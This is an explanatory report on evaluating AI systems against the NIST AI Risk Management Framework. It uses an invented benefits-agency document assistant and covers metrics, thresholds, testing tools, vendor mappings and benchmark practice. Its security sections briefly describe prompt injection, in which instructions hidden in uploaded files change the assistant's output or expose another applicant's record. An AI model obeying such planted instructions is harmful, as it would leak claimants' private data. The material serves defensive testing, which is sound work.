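# Automated tools for evaluating AI risk against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

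## What the framework asks for and what tools can test

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and treating the risks of artificial intelligence systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

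The framework covers whole AI systems, not only AI models. A language model is usually one component of a system, alongside the documents it can search, the standing instructions that precede each question, and the access controls. A failure can begin in any of these components. NIST also calls AI systems "socio-technical" because their risks depend partly on who operates them and in what setting.

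In an invented example, a federal benefits agency plans to give its 600 caseworkers a document assistant. A caseworker types a question, search software finds passages in policy manuals and claimants' files, and a commercial language model writes an answer from those passages. The agency expects 10,000 questions a week. The AI RMF gives it a list of things to establish about the assistant, but no test questions, pass mark or software. Automated tools can supply part of what is missing, and the US Army has called for such tools.

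### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles and accountability across the whole organisation.
- **Map** establishes the context: what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure** covers testing and the tracking of risks over time.
- **Manage** covers the decisions that follow, including whether to go ahead with the system at all.

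Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are numbered statements of an outcome. There are 72 subcategories: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage.

The subcategory statements are short and general. Measure 2.7 calls for an organisation to evaluate and document the security and resilience of its system, as identified under Map. It does not specify any attack, number of attempts or tolerable success rate. Map 3.5 calls for an organisation to define and document its processes for human oversight, but lets it decide what those processes are. NIST also offers a companion Playbook of suggested actions for each subcategory, which is voluntary, like the framework.

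NIST expects most users to set up governance first, then start with Map and go on to Measure or Manage, returning to earlier steps as they learn more. At the benefits agency, the mapping team would record that claimants' files contain medical details and that the assistant might show them to a caseworker with no right to see them. Testers would then measure how often that happens, and managers would use the result to choose between adding a filter, tightening access rules and cancelling the project. The agency could also cancel the project before testing, since the mapping work should give it enough information for a first decision on whether to build the assistant.

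Most of the work for automated tools lies in the second category of Measure, which is about trustworthiness. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

1. valid and reliable
2. safe
3. secure and resilient
4. accountable and transparent
5. explainable and interpretable
6. privacy-enhanced
7. fair, with harmful bias managed

Measure 2.5 to 2.11 cover these characteristics one by one in the same order. The characteristics can conflict. For example, an assistant that refuses every question involving a medical record protects privacy well but is of little use to a caseworker handling a disability claim. NIST does not rank privacy and usefulness, but it expects measurement to give managers a traceable basis for choosing between them.

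NIST calls the technical work TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that developers built what the specification describes. Validation checks, with evidence, that a system is fit for its intended use. An assistant can meet its specification and still fail validation if the specification left out something caseworkers need. Measure 2.3 calls for measuring performance under conditions similar to those of deployment. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. If the items are law-school exam questions, a high score is weak evidence that an assistant can handle questions about an agency's own manuals. NIST has separate guidance on benchmarks for language models.

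### Risk, tolerance and the missing pass mark

The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Map 5.1 calls for estimates of the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, based on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback.

Risk depends on both how often a failure happens and how much harm it does. Suppose the assistant cites a superseded rule in 2% of its answers and reveals a record to the wrong caseworker in one answer out of 20,000. At 10,000 questions a week, the agency would see about 200 outdated answers every week and one disclosure every two weeks. If an outdated answer costs $15 in staff time to correct and a disclosure costs $10,000 in notices and legal work, the expected weekly losses are $3,000 from outdated answers and $5,000 from disclosures. Disclosures are therefore the larger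 risk, though a count of failures alone would rank them lower. NIST does not prescribe this multiplication, and many harms, including the claimant's loss of privacy, have no agreed price.

The 2% in this example is a failure rate, the share of cases in which a defined failure occurs. Baseline risk is the estimated likelihood and severity of harm before the agency adds any new mitigations. Residual risk is the risk that remains after those mitigations. Measure 2.6 calls for the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the residual risk is within its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept.

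The organisation sets the limit for that last condition, as Map 1.5 calls on it to determine and document its own tolerances. Suppose testers ask the assistant 500 questions and find 10 outdated answers, a failure rate of 2% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. The benefits agency, whose caseworkers check each answer against the manual, may have set its limit at 5%, in which case it can accept the result. Another agency, which lets the same assistant answer the public directly, may have set its limit at 0.5% and would have to reject the same result.

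So no model can "pass" the AI RMF. NIST states that the actions in it "do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may apply all the subcategories or select some of them. Testing the model alone also could not cover every subcategory. For example, sending questions to a language model cannot establish whether executives take responsibility for decisions on risk, which is the subject of Govern 2.3. The framework is voluntary, although a contract or an agency's own policy can make parts of it binding on a supplier. When a vendor advertises a model as "NIST AI RMF compliant", the buyer still needs to know which subcategories the vendor addressed, what evidence it has, and whose risk tolerance it used.

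### The Generative AI Profile

NIST wrote version 1.0 for all kinds of AI, from credit scoring to image recognition, and finished it only weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In July 2024 it added the Generative AI Profile, a companion document on systems that produce text, images, sound or code. A NIST profile applies the framework's general outcomes to a particular technology or setting. This one describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and links about 200 suggested actions to the framework's numbered subcategories.

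| Risk in the profile | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources that training and operation consume |
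| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse treatment of some groups, or outputs that grow too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on the system, or other poor arrangements between people and machine |
| Information integrity | False or misleading material that spreads at scale |
| Information security | Attacks on the system, and attacks that the system makes easier |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets |
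| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Faults that enter through other companies' models, data or software |

The list is a better starting point for a tester than the seven characteristics because most of its entries describe something that can visibly go wrong, but the entries still need sorting. For the document assistant, confabulation, data privacy and information security are obvious things to test. Over-reliance deserves the same attention, but testing the software alone can't measure it because it depends on how caseworkers treat fluent answers. Weapons information matters less for a tool that answers from benefits manuals, though the underlying commercial model may well contain some, and the agency should record why it gave that risk low priority.

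### Revision and renaming

Version 1.0 is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes at the top of its online text. The instruction clearly covers Govern 3, which explicitly mentions diversity, equity and inclusion, and Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish context. It is less clear whether the instruction covers Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias. The subcategories on security and privacy contain none of these terms.

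Official terminology has also changed. On 29 September 2026, Robles (2026) reported on a new order from the administration in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. By the next day, NIST's general topic page on AI had been retitled *Super intelligence* (2017), though it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The NIST centre that tests advanced models, formerly CAISI, is now called CAISSI, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft document.

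Official documents use "super intelligence", or SI, to cover ordinary AI as well as machines far beyond human ability. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, counts credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service among the uses of SI in its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). The benefits agency's assistant would also be an SI system. An evaluator looking for current federal guidance therefore has to search for both "AI" and "super intelligence".

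On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, and asked for public comment. The accompanying diagram shows the same four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The draft may still change, and subcategory numbers such as Measure 2.7 come from version 1.0, which remains the finished text. Evaluators who file test results by subcategory would be wise to record the framework's version beside each number, so that a later renumbering doesn't attach old evidence to the wrong outcome.

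### The other "RMF"

The AI Risk Management Framework is separate from NIST's older Risk Management Framework, Special Publication 800-37, which defence documents commonly call "the RMF". NIST's *Risk Management Framework Update* announced the second revision of the older framework. This revision applies to information systems and the organisations that run them, and it covers security and privacy throughout a system's life. NIST says its purpose is to protect critical assets from cybersecurity threats and to protect individuals' privacy.

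SP 800-37 sets out a seven-step process, whereas the functions of the AI RMF need not follow a fixed order. The second revision of SP 800-37 added the first step, "Prepare", according to the trade news service PubKGroup. The other six steps are to categorise the system, select security controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. At the authorisation step, a named official accepts the risk and signs a permission to operate, which the AI RMF does not require.

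The document assistant would come under both frameworks. As an information system on a federal network, it needs authorisation under SP 800-37, for which assessors examine controls such as encryption, user accounts and logging. Those controls could all work properly while the model kept citing a repealed rule, a failure that the AI RMF covers. The two frameworks overlap on security, so a weakness in access control can mean the assistant falls short of both.

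Version numbers add to the confusion. PubKGroup called the second revision of SP 800-37 "Risk Management Framework 2.0" before its release, and the draft successor to the AI RMF now has nearly the same name. A contract that requires "RMF evidence" should cite the document in full.

### Four kinds of tool and their evidence

The software for this work falls into four broad kinds. Many products combine several of them, but each kind produces different evidence, which can support different subcategories of the framework.

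| Kind of tool | What it does | Evidence it produces | Subcategories it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner | Sends test items to a model or system, collects the answers and scores them | Failure rates on a known set of items, with every answer on file | Measure 2.3, 2.5, 2.11 |
| Red-team scanner | Generates hostile or misleading inputs and records which ones cause a failure | Working examples of attacks, and success rates by type of attack | Measure 2.6, 2.7, 2.10 |
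| Monitoring tool | Watches inputs, outputs and errors while the system is in use | Trends, alerts and records of incidents | Measure 2.4 and the tracking outcomes of Measure 3 |
| Documentation tool | Gathers settings, versions, results and approvals into a structured record | A trail from each claim back to a test and a responsible person | Measure 2.1, Govern 1.6 |

A test runner is the simplest of the four. One example is Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tester supplies questions and a scoring rule, and the program puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. The tester can then report a result such as "10 failures in 500 questions", and another team can rerun the same test after the supplier updates the model. How relevant the result is to the agency's work depends on the questions, which the program does not check.

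Ordinary questions are unlikely to expose rare failures. If the assistant reveals a record once in 20,000 answers, a run of 500 representative questions has about a 2.5% chance of catching a case. A red-team scanner such as garak, an open-source tool maintained by the chip company NVIDIA, tries to provoke failures. It may use disguised requests, or instructions hidden in a document that the assistant will read. Terms for such attacks vary between products. A draft report on adversarial machine learning, which NIST (2026) released in November, sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. This could give testers a common vocabulary for their results.

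A scanner's success rate measures how often the scanner's own attacks work. If 30 of 1,000 hostile inputs extract a protected record, the rate is 3%. Caseworkers seldom write attacks, so this doesn't mean that 3% of their questions will leak data. To estimate how often attacks would leak data in actual use, the agency also needs to estimate how often anyone would try one. A scan with no successful attack shows only that the attacks in that scanner failed under that day's settings.

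Test runners and scanners both need a way to decide whether an answer is a failure. When the correct answer is a date or a form number, the tool can simply compare the two. For free text, many tools use an automated grader, which is often itself a language model. Graders make mistakes, and one that misses half of the outdated citations would report a 1% failure rate when the true rate is 2%. Measure 2.13 calls for an evaluation of the testing methods themselves. In practice, people have to grade a sample of the same answers and compare their judgments with the automated grader's.

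Monitoring tools examine real use, which no test set reproduces exactly. They can show that wrong citations rose in the week after the agency replaced a manual. But a caseworker may act on a wrong answer before the tools detect it, and the tools catch only what they record and recognise. If nobody reports an outdated citation and no grader flags it, the answer will look like a success in the log.

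Documentation tools record what the other tools found in a form an auditor can follow, including the model version, the questions, the grader and who approved the result. They add no new knowledge about how the assistant behaves. Measure 2.1 calls for documentation of test sets, metrics and tools, and Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems. Readers may mistake a complete file for a good result. Some products use questionnaire answers to fill in text for all 72 subcategories, and that text is not evidence that anyone tested the assistant.

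On a fairly strict reading, only six subcategories (Measure 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.10 and 2.11) call for evidence that a program can produce mainly by sending inputs to a system. A more generous reader might add two or three. For most of the others, software can store the evidence, but people have to create it by setting a tolerance, consulting those the system affects or accepting responsibility. Under Measure 1.1, organisations start with their most significant risks and document those they will not or cannot measure, so the agency's file on the assistant should have an entry for over-reliance even if no tool ever measures it.

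## Turning the framework's outcomes into test requirements

Before an evaluator can test for an outcome such as Measure 2.3, on performance in deployment-like conditions, someone has to decide what counts as a failure, which cases to try and how many failures are too many. Five steps lead from an outcome to a test:

1. Define the system and its use.
2. List the people it could harm, and how.
3. Pick the subcategories that matter most.
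4. Write a testable claim for each of them.
5. Fix the metric, threshold, evidence and person responsible for each claim.

Testing starts only after step 5, because a team that has already seen a failure rate of 3% can easily argue that 4% was always acceptable. NIST does not prescribe this sequence, but *Measure*, its Playbook chapter on the Measure function, suggests most of the steps. For example, it suggests defining acceptable limits for a system's errors and what to do if the system exceeds them.

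### The system, its use and the people it could harm

The benefits agency's document assistant answers any question a caseworker types, which is too much to test at once. Suppose the agency first uses it only to read the 50,000 benefit applications that arrive each year and tell caseworkers which required documents are missing. A caseworker then writes to the applicant to ask for them. The assistant doesn't decide claims and can't send letters.

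Choong, Greene and colleagues, at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, offer a worksheet for this step. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, give it six elements, which the agency could fill in like this:

| Element | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | Generative AI lists the required documents missing from each application |
| Sector | Government, public benefits |
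| Users | Direct: 600 caseworkers. Indirect: applicants and their families |
| Intended outcomes | Earlier requests for missing documents, less time spent checking files |
| Expected impacts | Positive: faster decisions. Negative: needless requests, late payments, disclosure of records |
| Performance indicators and metrics | Share of applications with a false report, minutes per file, number of disclosures |

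The entry for indirect users matters most here because applicants bear most of the harm, even though they never use the assistant. The assistant's main failure is reporting that a document is missing when it is present. The applicant then gets a letter asking for a payslip she has already sent, and her payment is delayed while she sends it again. A rare but severe failure is disclosing another applicant's record. The assistant might include a stranger's medical report in its list, and a busy caseworker might copy that line into the letter.

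Choong and colleagues also turned such worksheets into detailed test scenarios. They interviewed 17 experts from US financial services, usually in hour-long sessions with two to four people from one organisation, and identified six uses of AI, including writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded the six uses in three steps. It wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics, and finally a short story of the system in use with an objective for the tester. The researchers reviewed the output and adjusted their prompts after each step. This process produced 107 scenarios, with NIST's Generative AI Profile as the reference for which risks to cover.

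One scenario for the agency might be titled "Two documents in one photograph". An applicant lays a payslip and a lease side by side and photographs them together. The assistant files the image as a lease and reports the payslip missing. The objective is to find out how often combined images cause a false report, so the testers know to collect such images.

The paper shows that the process is workable. The team had not yet run the scenarios against an AI system, so the paper doesn't show that they find more failures than a tester's own list would. The team also had not formally tested its scoring guide for judging whether a scenario is ready for use. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single list of risks may limit coverage. The agency can also use its complaints file, which should hold letters from people who had to send the same document twice. Even that file is incomplete,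 since an applicant who gives up after a needless request may never complain. The finance experts had a similar difficulty because banks seldom learn whether their reports of suspicious activity helped the police.

### Choosing subcategories and the amount of testing

Each harm falls under at least one subcategory. False reports of missing documents belong under Measure 2.3. Disclosure belongs under Measure 2.10 (privacy) and also under Measure 2.7 (security), because someone could provoke it deliberately. The test results depend on sound measurement (Measure 2.13) and on assessors with no stake in them (Measure 1.3).

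Of the other subcategories worth testing, fairness (Measure 2.11) would probably come next, because the assistant may read foreign documents or poor photographs less well, and some groups of applicants send more of those. Measure 1.1 calls for a list of unmeasured risks, and NIST suggests giving a reason for each and recording which metrics the organisation considered and rejected. One line per omission is enough to show a later reviewer that the team made it deliberately.

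How much testing is enough depends on the risk. Patrick Hall, a co-author of NIST's 2022 publication on bias in AI, and Daniel Atherton have proposed a simple rule. Hall and Atherton (2024), in *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, an online collection of drafts, sort systems into three tiers:

- **Low risk:** model testing only, much of it automated.
- **Medium risk:** model testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail.
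- **High risk:** both of these, plus structured experiments and human feedback.

An organisation finds its tier by rating the impact and likelihood of an incident on scales that Hall and Atherton adapted from an older NIST guide. An incident that happens more than 100 times a year gets the highest likelihood rating. With 50,000 applications, false reports get that rating if they affect more than 0.2% of them. A disclosure that happens once in several years gets a "low" likelihood rating.

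The rule is useful, but it has two weaknesses. The agency doesn't know how likely a failure is before testing, so its first rating is partly a guess. A scheme that combines likelihood and impact into one label can also place a rare, severe failure in a low tier. That tier uses only model testing, the method least likely to find such a failure.

A better approach is to set the tier by severity alone when the harm is hard to undo. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises weighing the magnitude of an impact as well as its likelihood, especially where the effects are irreversible or catastrophic. Disclosing an applicant's diagnosis to a stranger can't be undone, so the agency puts the assistant in the high tier and accepts the cost of all three kinds of testing. In the structured experiment, the agency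 could give caseworkers lists with known errors and count how many of those errors end up in letters, which a scan of the software wouldn't reveal.

### Claims, metrics and thresholds

A claim is testable if a result could prove it wrong. For example, the untestable claim "The assistant is accurate" could be replaced with "The assistant wrongly reports a document as missing in at most 2% of applications like last year's."

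The words "of applications" matter. Suppose testers run 1,000 applications, each of which requires five documents. Of the 5,000 required documents, 4,500 are present and 500 are missing. The assistant correctly reports 475 of the missing ones, but it also reports 18 present documents as missing, each in a different application. Its failure rate could be any of these:

- 18 of 4,500 present documents, or 0.4%
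- 18 of 1,000 applications, or 1.8%
- 18 of the 493 documents it reported missing, or 3.7%

The assistant meets a 2% limit on two of these metrics but not on the third. The agency chooses the share of applications because each affected application means one needless letter and one late payment.

A single metric is also easy to game. An assistant that never reported anything missing would have a perfect score for false reports but be useless. NIST suggests measuring both false positives and false negatives, so the agency adds a second claim that the assistant finds at least 95% of the missing documents. In the example, 475 of 500 is exactly 95%.

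Chance also affects the test result. With 18 failures in 1,000 applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.1% to 2.8%, so the true failure rate may well be above the limit. The agency can decide beforehand that the upper end of the interval must be below 2%. Under that rule, 18 failures are too many, but 10 are acceptable because the interval is then about 0.5% to 1.8%.

One defensible basis for the 2% limit is the performance of people doing the same work. If an audit of past letters found that caseworkers needlessly asked for a document in 3% of applications, a limit of 2% would make the assistant a modest improvement. The agency might still want a lower limit, or accept a higher one in exchange for speed. In the AI RMF, NIST advises using human judgement to choose both the metrics and their exact thresholds. A testing tool's default pass mark is also a human judgement,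 but somebody made it without knowing about the agency's applicants.

An evaluator can search for candidate metrics in NIST's *Metrology Center*, an online catalogue that links metrics, methods and tools to the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST does not endorse the entries or vouch for their suitability. Names alone are a poor guide, since the catalogue has two metrics called "Attack Success Rate". The security version is the percentage of hostile inputs that a system misclassifies. The privacy version is the share of test cases in which an adversary correctly links a person to an identity or a sensitive attribute. Neither quite measures how often the assistant shows one applicant's record in another's file, so the agency has to write its own full definition.

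The last two items are the evidence and the person responsible. The evidence is a file that a sceptical reader could open, containing every input and answer, the model version, the settings and the date. The person responsible decides what happens if the result misses the threshold, and shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

### The agency's requirements

The table applies the five steps to the assistant. All the figures are invented.

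| Subcategory | Claim and threshold | A tool can test | A tool can only document | People must judge (and who answers for it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.3: performance in deployment-like conditions | False "missing" reports in under 2% of applications; at least 95% of missing documents found | Both rates, on a sample of past applications with their original scans | Differences between the test and daily work | Whether the sample is realistic and 2% is tolerable (head of claims) |
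| Measure 2.7: security | At most 5 of 1,000 hostile files change the assistant's list; none opens another applicant's file | Known attacks, such as instructions hidden in an uploaded document | Which attacks the testers tried, on which version | Which attackers are plausible and what they would want (security officer) |
| Measure 2.10: privacy | No planted record appears in the wrong file in 3,000 attempts | Answers and search logs, for text from planted records | Who may see which records, and how long logs last | Whether a detail identifies someone even without a name (privacy officer) |
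| Measure 2.13: whether the measurements work | Two people's labels agree with a kappa of at least 0.8; the automated grader misses at most 5% of failures | Agreement between labels, and between grader and people | Changes to labelling rules and grader | Whether the metric captures the harm to applicants (head of evaluation) |
| Measure 1.3: independent assessors | People outside the project choose the final test cases and can report a failure without its approval | Nothing | Who chose, ran and approved each test | Whether the assessors are independent in practice (inspector general) |

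For the privacy row, the testers create records for invented applicants, each with a unique phrase, and place them among the files. A program then looks for those phrases where they don't belong, so the test needs no automated grader and exposes no real person. Even if 3,000 ordinary attempts produced no disclosure, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, or 50 disclosures a year. The agency therefore also needs a program to check the log for every application and confirm that the search software fetched passages only from the applicant's own file.

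The "kappa" in the row for Measure 2.13 is Cohen's kappa, another entry in NIST's catalogue. It measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clerks label the same documents as present or missing and agree on 95% of them. Each clerk marks 90% as present, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, which is below the agency's limit of 0.8 despite the high raw agreement. The likely cause is an unclear rule, for example on whether an illegible photograph of a payslip counts as a payslip. Until the agency settles that, a failure rate of 2% partly depends on which clerk labelled the documents.

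Software helps least with Measure 1.3. It can record that an outside assessor approved a test, but not whether the assessor felt free to refuse. NIST suggests checking whether assessors have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find problems.

### Guidance written for model developers

Evaluators filling in the rows can draw on the 2025 profile by Barrett and colleagues, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, which goes through the AI RMF subcategory by subcategory. The profile is mainly for companies that develop large general-purpose models, though Barrett and colleagues expect it to help those who build applications on these models too. Under most of the Measure subcategories, they identify the NIST actions they consider most valuable and add their own advice where large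 models differ from other software.

The profile adds much more new advice for some measures than for others. For Measure 2.3, it selects actions from NIST's Playbook and points to Dioptra, NIST's software for testing AI systems. For Measure 2.13, it repeats the Generative AI Profile's advice to build an error model for each metric, which means estimating how far the metric could be wrong and showing that it captures the intended concept. Calculating kappa is a small part of this. For Measure 1.3, the profile goes further and recommends test teams separate enough from development to be relatively unbiased, rewards for outsiders who find faults, and legal protection for independent researchers.

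The longest of the five entries is on security. Much of it concerns the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which is a matter for the agency's supplier. It also recommends testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. This applies directly to an assistant that reads files from strangers. Barrett and colleagues warn that testers may find such a weakness without anyone knowing how to fix it, so the agency should plan what to do if the assistant can't meet the threshold.

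The profile's privacy entry begins with the danger that a general-purpose model may reveal personal details from its training data. The agency's assistant is more likely to expose such details by retrieving the wrong file, so a team that copied the entry unchanged could test the less important risk. The profile's warning that logs of past use can contain sensitive information still applies, because the assistant's logs will contain a lot of it.

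Perhaps the profile's most useful advice for the agency, under Measure 1.1, is not to ignore a risk because it is hard to measure. When a risk cannot yet feasibly be quantified, Barrett and colleagues recommend using qualitative methods and keeping the risk on a list for later. They also quote a guideline from the AI company Anthropic that experts need to spend 100 hours or more probing a model in a single domain. The agency may not need that much, but an afternoon with a scanner is clearly far less effort than the guideline describes.

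According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the Berkeley centre has since published a 67-page profile for AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. The agency would need to consult the profile if it ever let the assistant send the letters itself.

### What a vendor's label covers

Some testing tools let users skip all five steps. The user selects "NIST AI RMF" from a menu, and the tool runs tests that its maker has already assigned to the subcategories. Promptfoo, a red-team scanner, is a good example because its maker publishes the whole mapping. The table compares parts of Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* with NIST's own outcomes.

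| Subcategory | NIST's outcome | Promptfoo's description | Tests in Promptfoo's mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.1 | Documentation of test sets, metrics and tools | Much the same | Leaks of personal data |
| Measure 2.3 | Performance in deployment-like conditions | Much the same | Unauthorised actions |
| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the system in production | Regular evaluation for safety risks | Unauthorised actions, misinformation |
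| Measure 2.8 | Risks to transparency and accountability | Privacy and data protection | Access control |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | Much the same | Harassment, hate, insults |
| Measure 2.13 | Effectiveness of the testing methods | Effectiveness of transparency methods | Unauthorised actions |

In three of these rows, the description doesn't match the outcome NIST published under that number. In the other three, the description is close, but the tests are barely related to it. An assistant could always be polite and still misread more documents from one group of applicants than from another, and a test for insults would not detect the difference.

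The row for Measure 2.3 shows how a pass can mislead. Promptfoo's only test for this measure checks whether an AI system takes actions it has no permission to take. The agency's assistant can't take any actions, so it would almost certainly pass, even if it reported a present document as missing in one of every ten applications and caused 5,000 needless letters a year. The test result would be correct, but it would not be evidence for the claim the agency needs to check. The same test is also used for Measure 2.13, so the irrelevant pass would also count as proof that the agency's measurements work.

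The mapping omits Measure 1.3, which is reasonable for a scanner. Promptfoo also states that environmental impact, stakeholder feedback and business value need work beyond automated tests. The list should also include documentation and the rules for human participants, and it does not fit well with the statement that the full set "tests your AI system against all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria".

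Other vendors condense the result further. A sample report in *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, the documentation of another testing tool, gives a system an "Overall Risk" of 78% for the AI RMF, with a pass for Measure 1.1 and a fail for Measure 2.1. The tool bases each verdict on the outcomes of its attacks, but Measure 2.1 is about whether the organisation documented its tests, which no attack on a model can establish. *NIST / AI RMF 1.0*, an entry in the catalogue of the evaluation company LatticeFlow, lists the framework but acknowledges that no evaluation mapping exists yet.

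More careful mappings specify how two items relate. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links the AI RMF to a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. It gives each link a label, such as "subset of" or "intersects with", and a number for its strength. These labels can show that a control covers only part of an outcome. However, the mapping compares only texts, so even the strongest link is not evidence of how an organisation's system behaves.

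The scanner's tests can still be useful. Promptfoo's access-control set checks whether a user can obtain someone else's record by asking for it, which is very close to the agency's worst failure. Promptfoo files this check under Measure 2.8, so an evaluator who selected only Measures 2.7 and 2.10 would miss it. An evaluator who started from the claim about disclosure would look for such a test, run it and file the result under Measure 2.10.

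## Designing and choosing benchmarks

The benefits agency's claims set limits on particular failures. To test those claims, the agency needs test items, meaning applications with known answers, to score the assistant against. It can take items from an existing benchmark or collect its own. NIST's main guidance for both approaches is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which the centre now called CAISSI released as a draft in January 2026.

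NIST announced its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

The comment period for the AI 800-2 draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since, under that number or another. NIST's numbering has changed, however. In November 2026 it assigned SP 2400-801, a number outside the AI 800 series, to a new CAISSI draft on how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks. The final AI 800-2 could also be renumbered, so it is safer to search for it by title.

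### From objective to report

AI 800-2 divides an evaluation into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has since built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators.

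An evaluator first decides what the test is for, because a test for choosing between two suppliers differs from a test for deciding whether to deploy. The evaluator then defines the construct, the ability or behaviour that the test should measure. The agency's construct is the assistant's ability to tell which required documents an application lacks. This has two parts, knowing which documents the rules require and recognising them in the file. The network advises measuring such parts separately, because a combined score wouldn't show whether a false report about a payslip came from a blurred photograph or an outdated rule.

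The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks, reads some of their items, and records whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or only something related. A public benchmark of questions about scanned invoices, for example, would measure only something related to the agency's construct. It could help the agency choose between two models, but it couldn't support a claim about 2% of benefit applications. If the benchmark were "saturated", meaning the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish them, it wouldn't help with the choice either.

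The objective also determines whether averages or extremes matter more. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft already allows high-stakes assessments to focus on worst-case behaviour. An average suits the agency's false reports, which are fairly common and usually reversible. For disclosures of medical records, the agency needs to know the worst that can happen.

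In the second stage, the evaluator designs the protocol, which is the full set of procedures for the test. The draft has four principles for it:

- **Comparability:** results from different models or versions should be comparable. The scoring should always be the same, but the network accepts different prompts if the aim is to see each model at its best.
- **External validity:** test conditions should resemble real use, so the agency needs applicants' own photographs, including crooked and badly lit ones.
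- **Cost control:** the number of items and repeats has to fit the budget.
- **Performance optimisation:** evaluators may adjust prompts and settings to bring out the ability they want to measure.

Tuning an assistant on the same items used to test it can easily make its failure rate look too low. If a developer tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions on the same 200 applications, and every version has a true failure rate of 3%, each will fail about six times on average. But if the failures are independent, the luckiest version will probably fail only about twice, and the developer will report a rate of 1%. The International Network calls this kind of mistake one of the most common and consequential in the field. It recommends splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test, which nobody looks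 at until the tuning is over. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, since the absolute size of each set matters more.

The evaluator should also record the model's settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its answers. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Two companies may also host the same model with materially different capabilities. The network suggests running small trials before the full evaluation, keeping complete logs, and reading the transcripts of failures. At the agency, reading the transcripts might reveal that the assistant had found every document but listed them in a format that the scoring program couldn't read.

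In the third stage, the evaluator analyses and reports the results. The draft identifies two sources of chance variation: the model may answer the same item differently next time, and a different set of items might have given a different result. It suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The agency couldn't publish transcripts full of medical details, but it could show them to its inspector general. The draft also calls for qualified claims. For example, the agency could replace "The assistant is 99% accurate" with "Version 3 made a false report in 10 of 1,000 applications drawn at random from last year's, with the settings listed here."

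### What commenters want NIST to add

The Princeton researchers argue that benchmarks mostly measure capability, or how often a system succeeds, and neglect reliability. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same outcome.
- **Robustness:** whether the system copes with reworded requests and technical faults.
- **Predictability:** whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
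- **Safety:** how severe its failures are.

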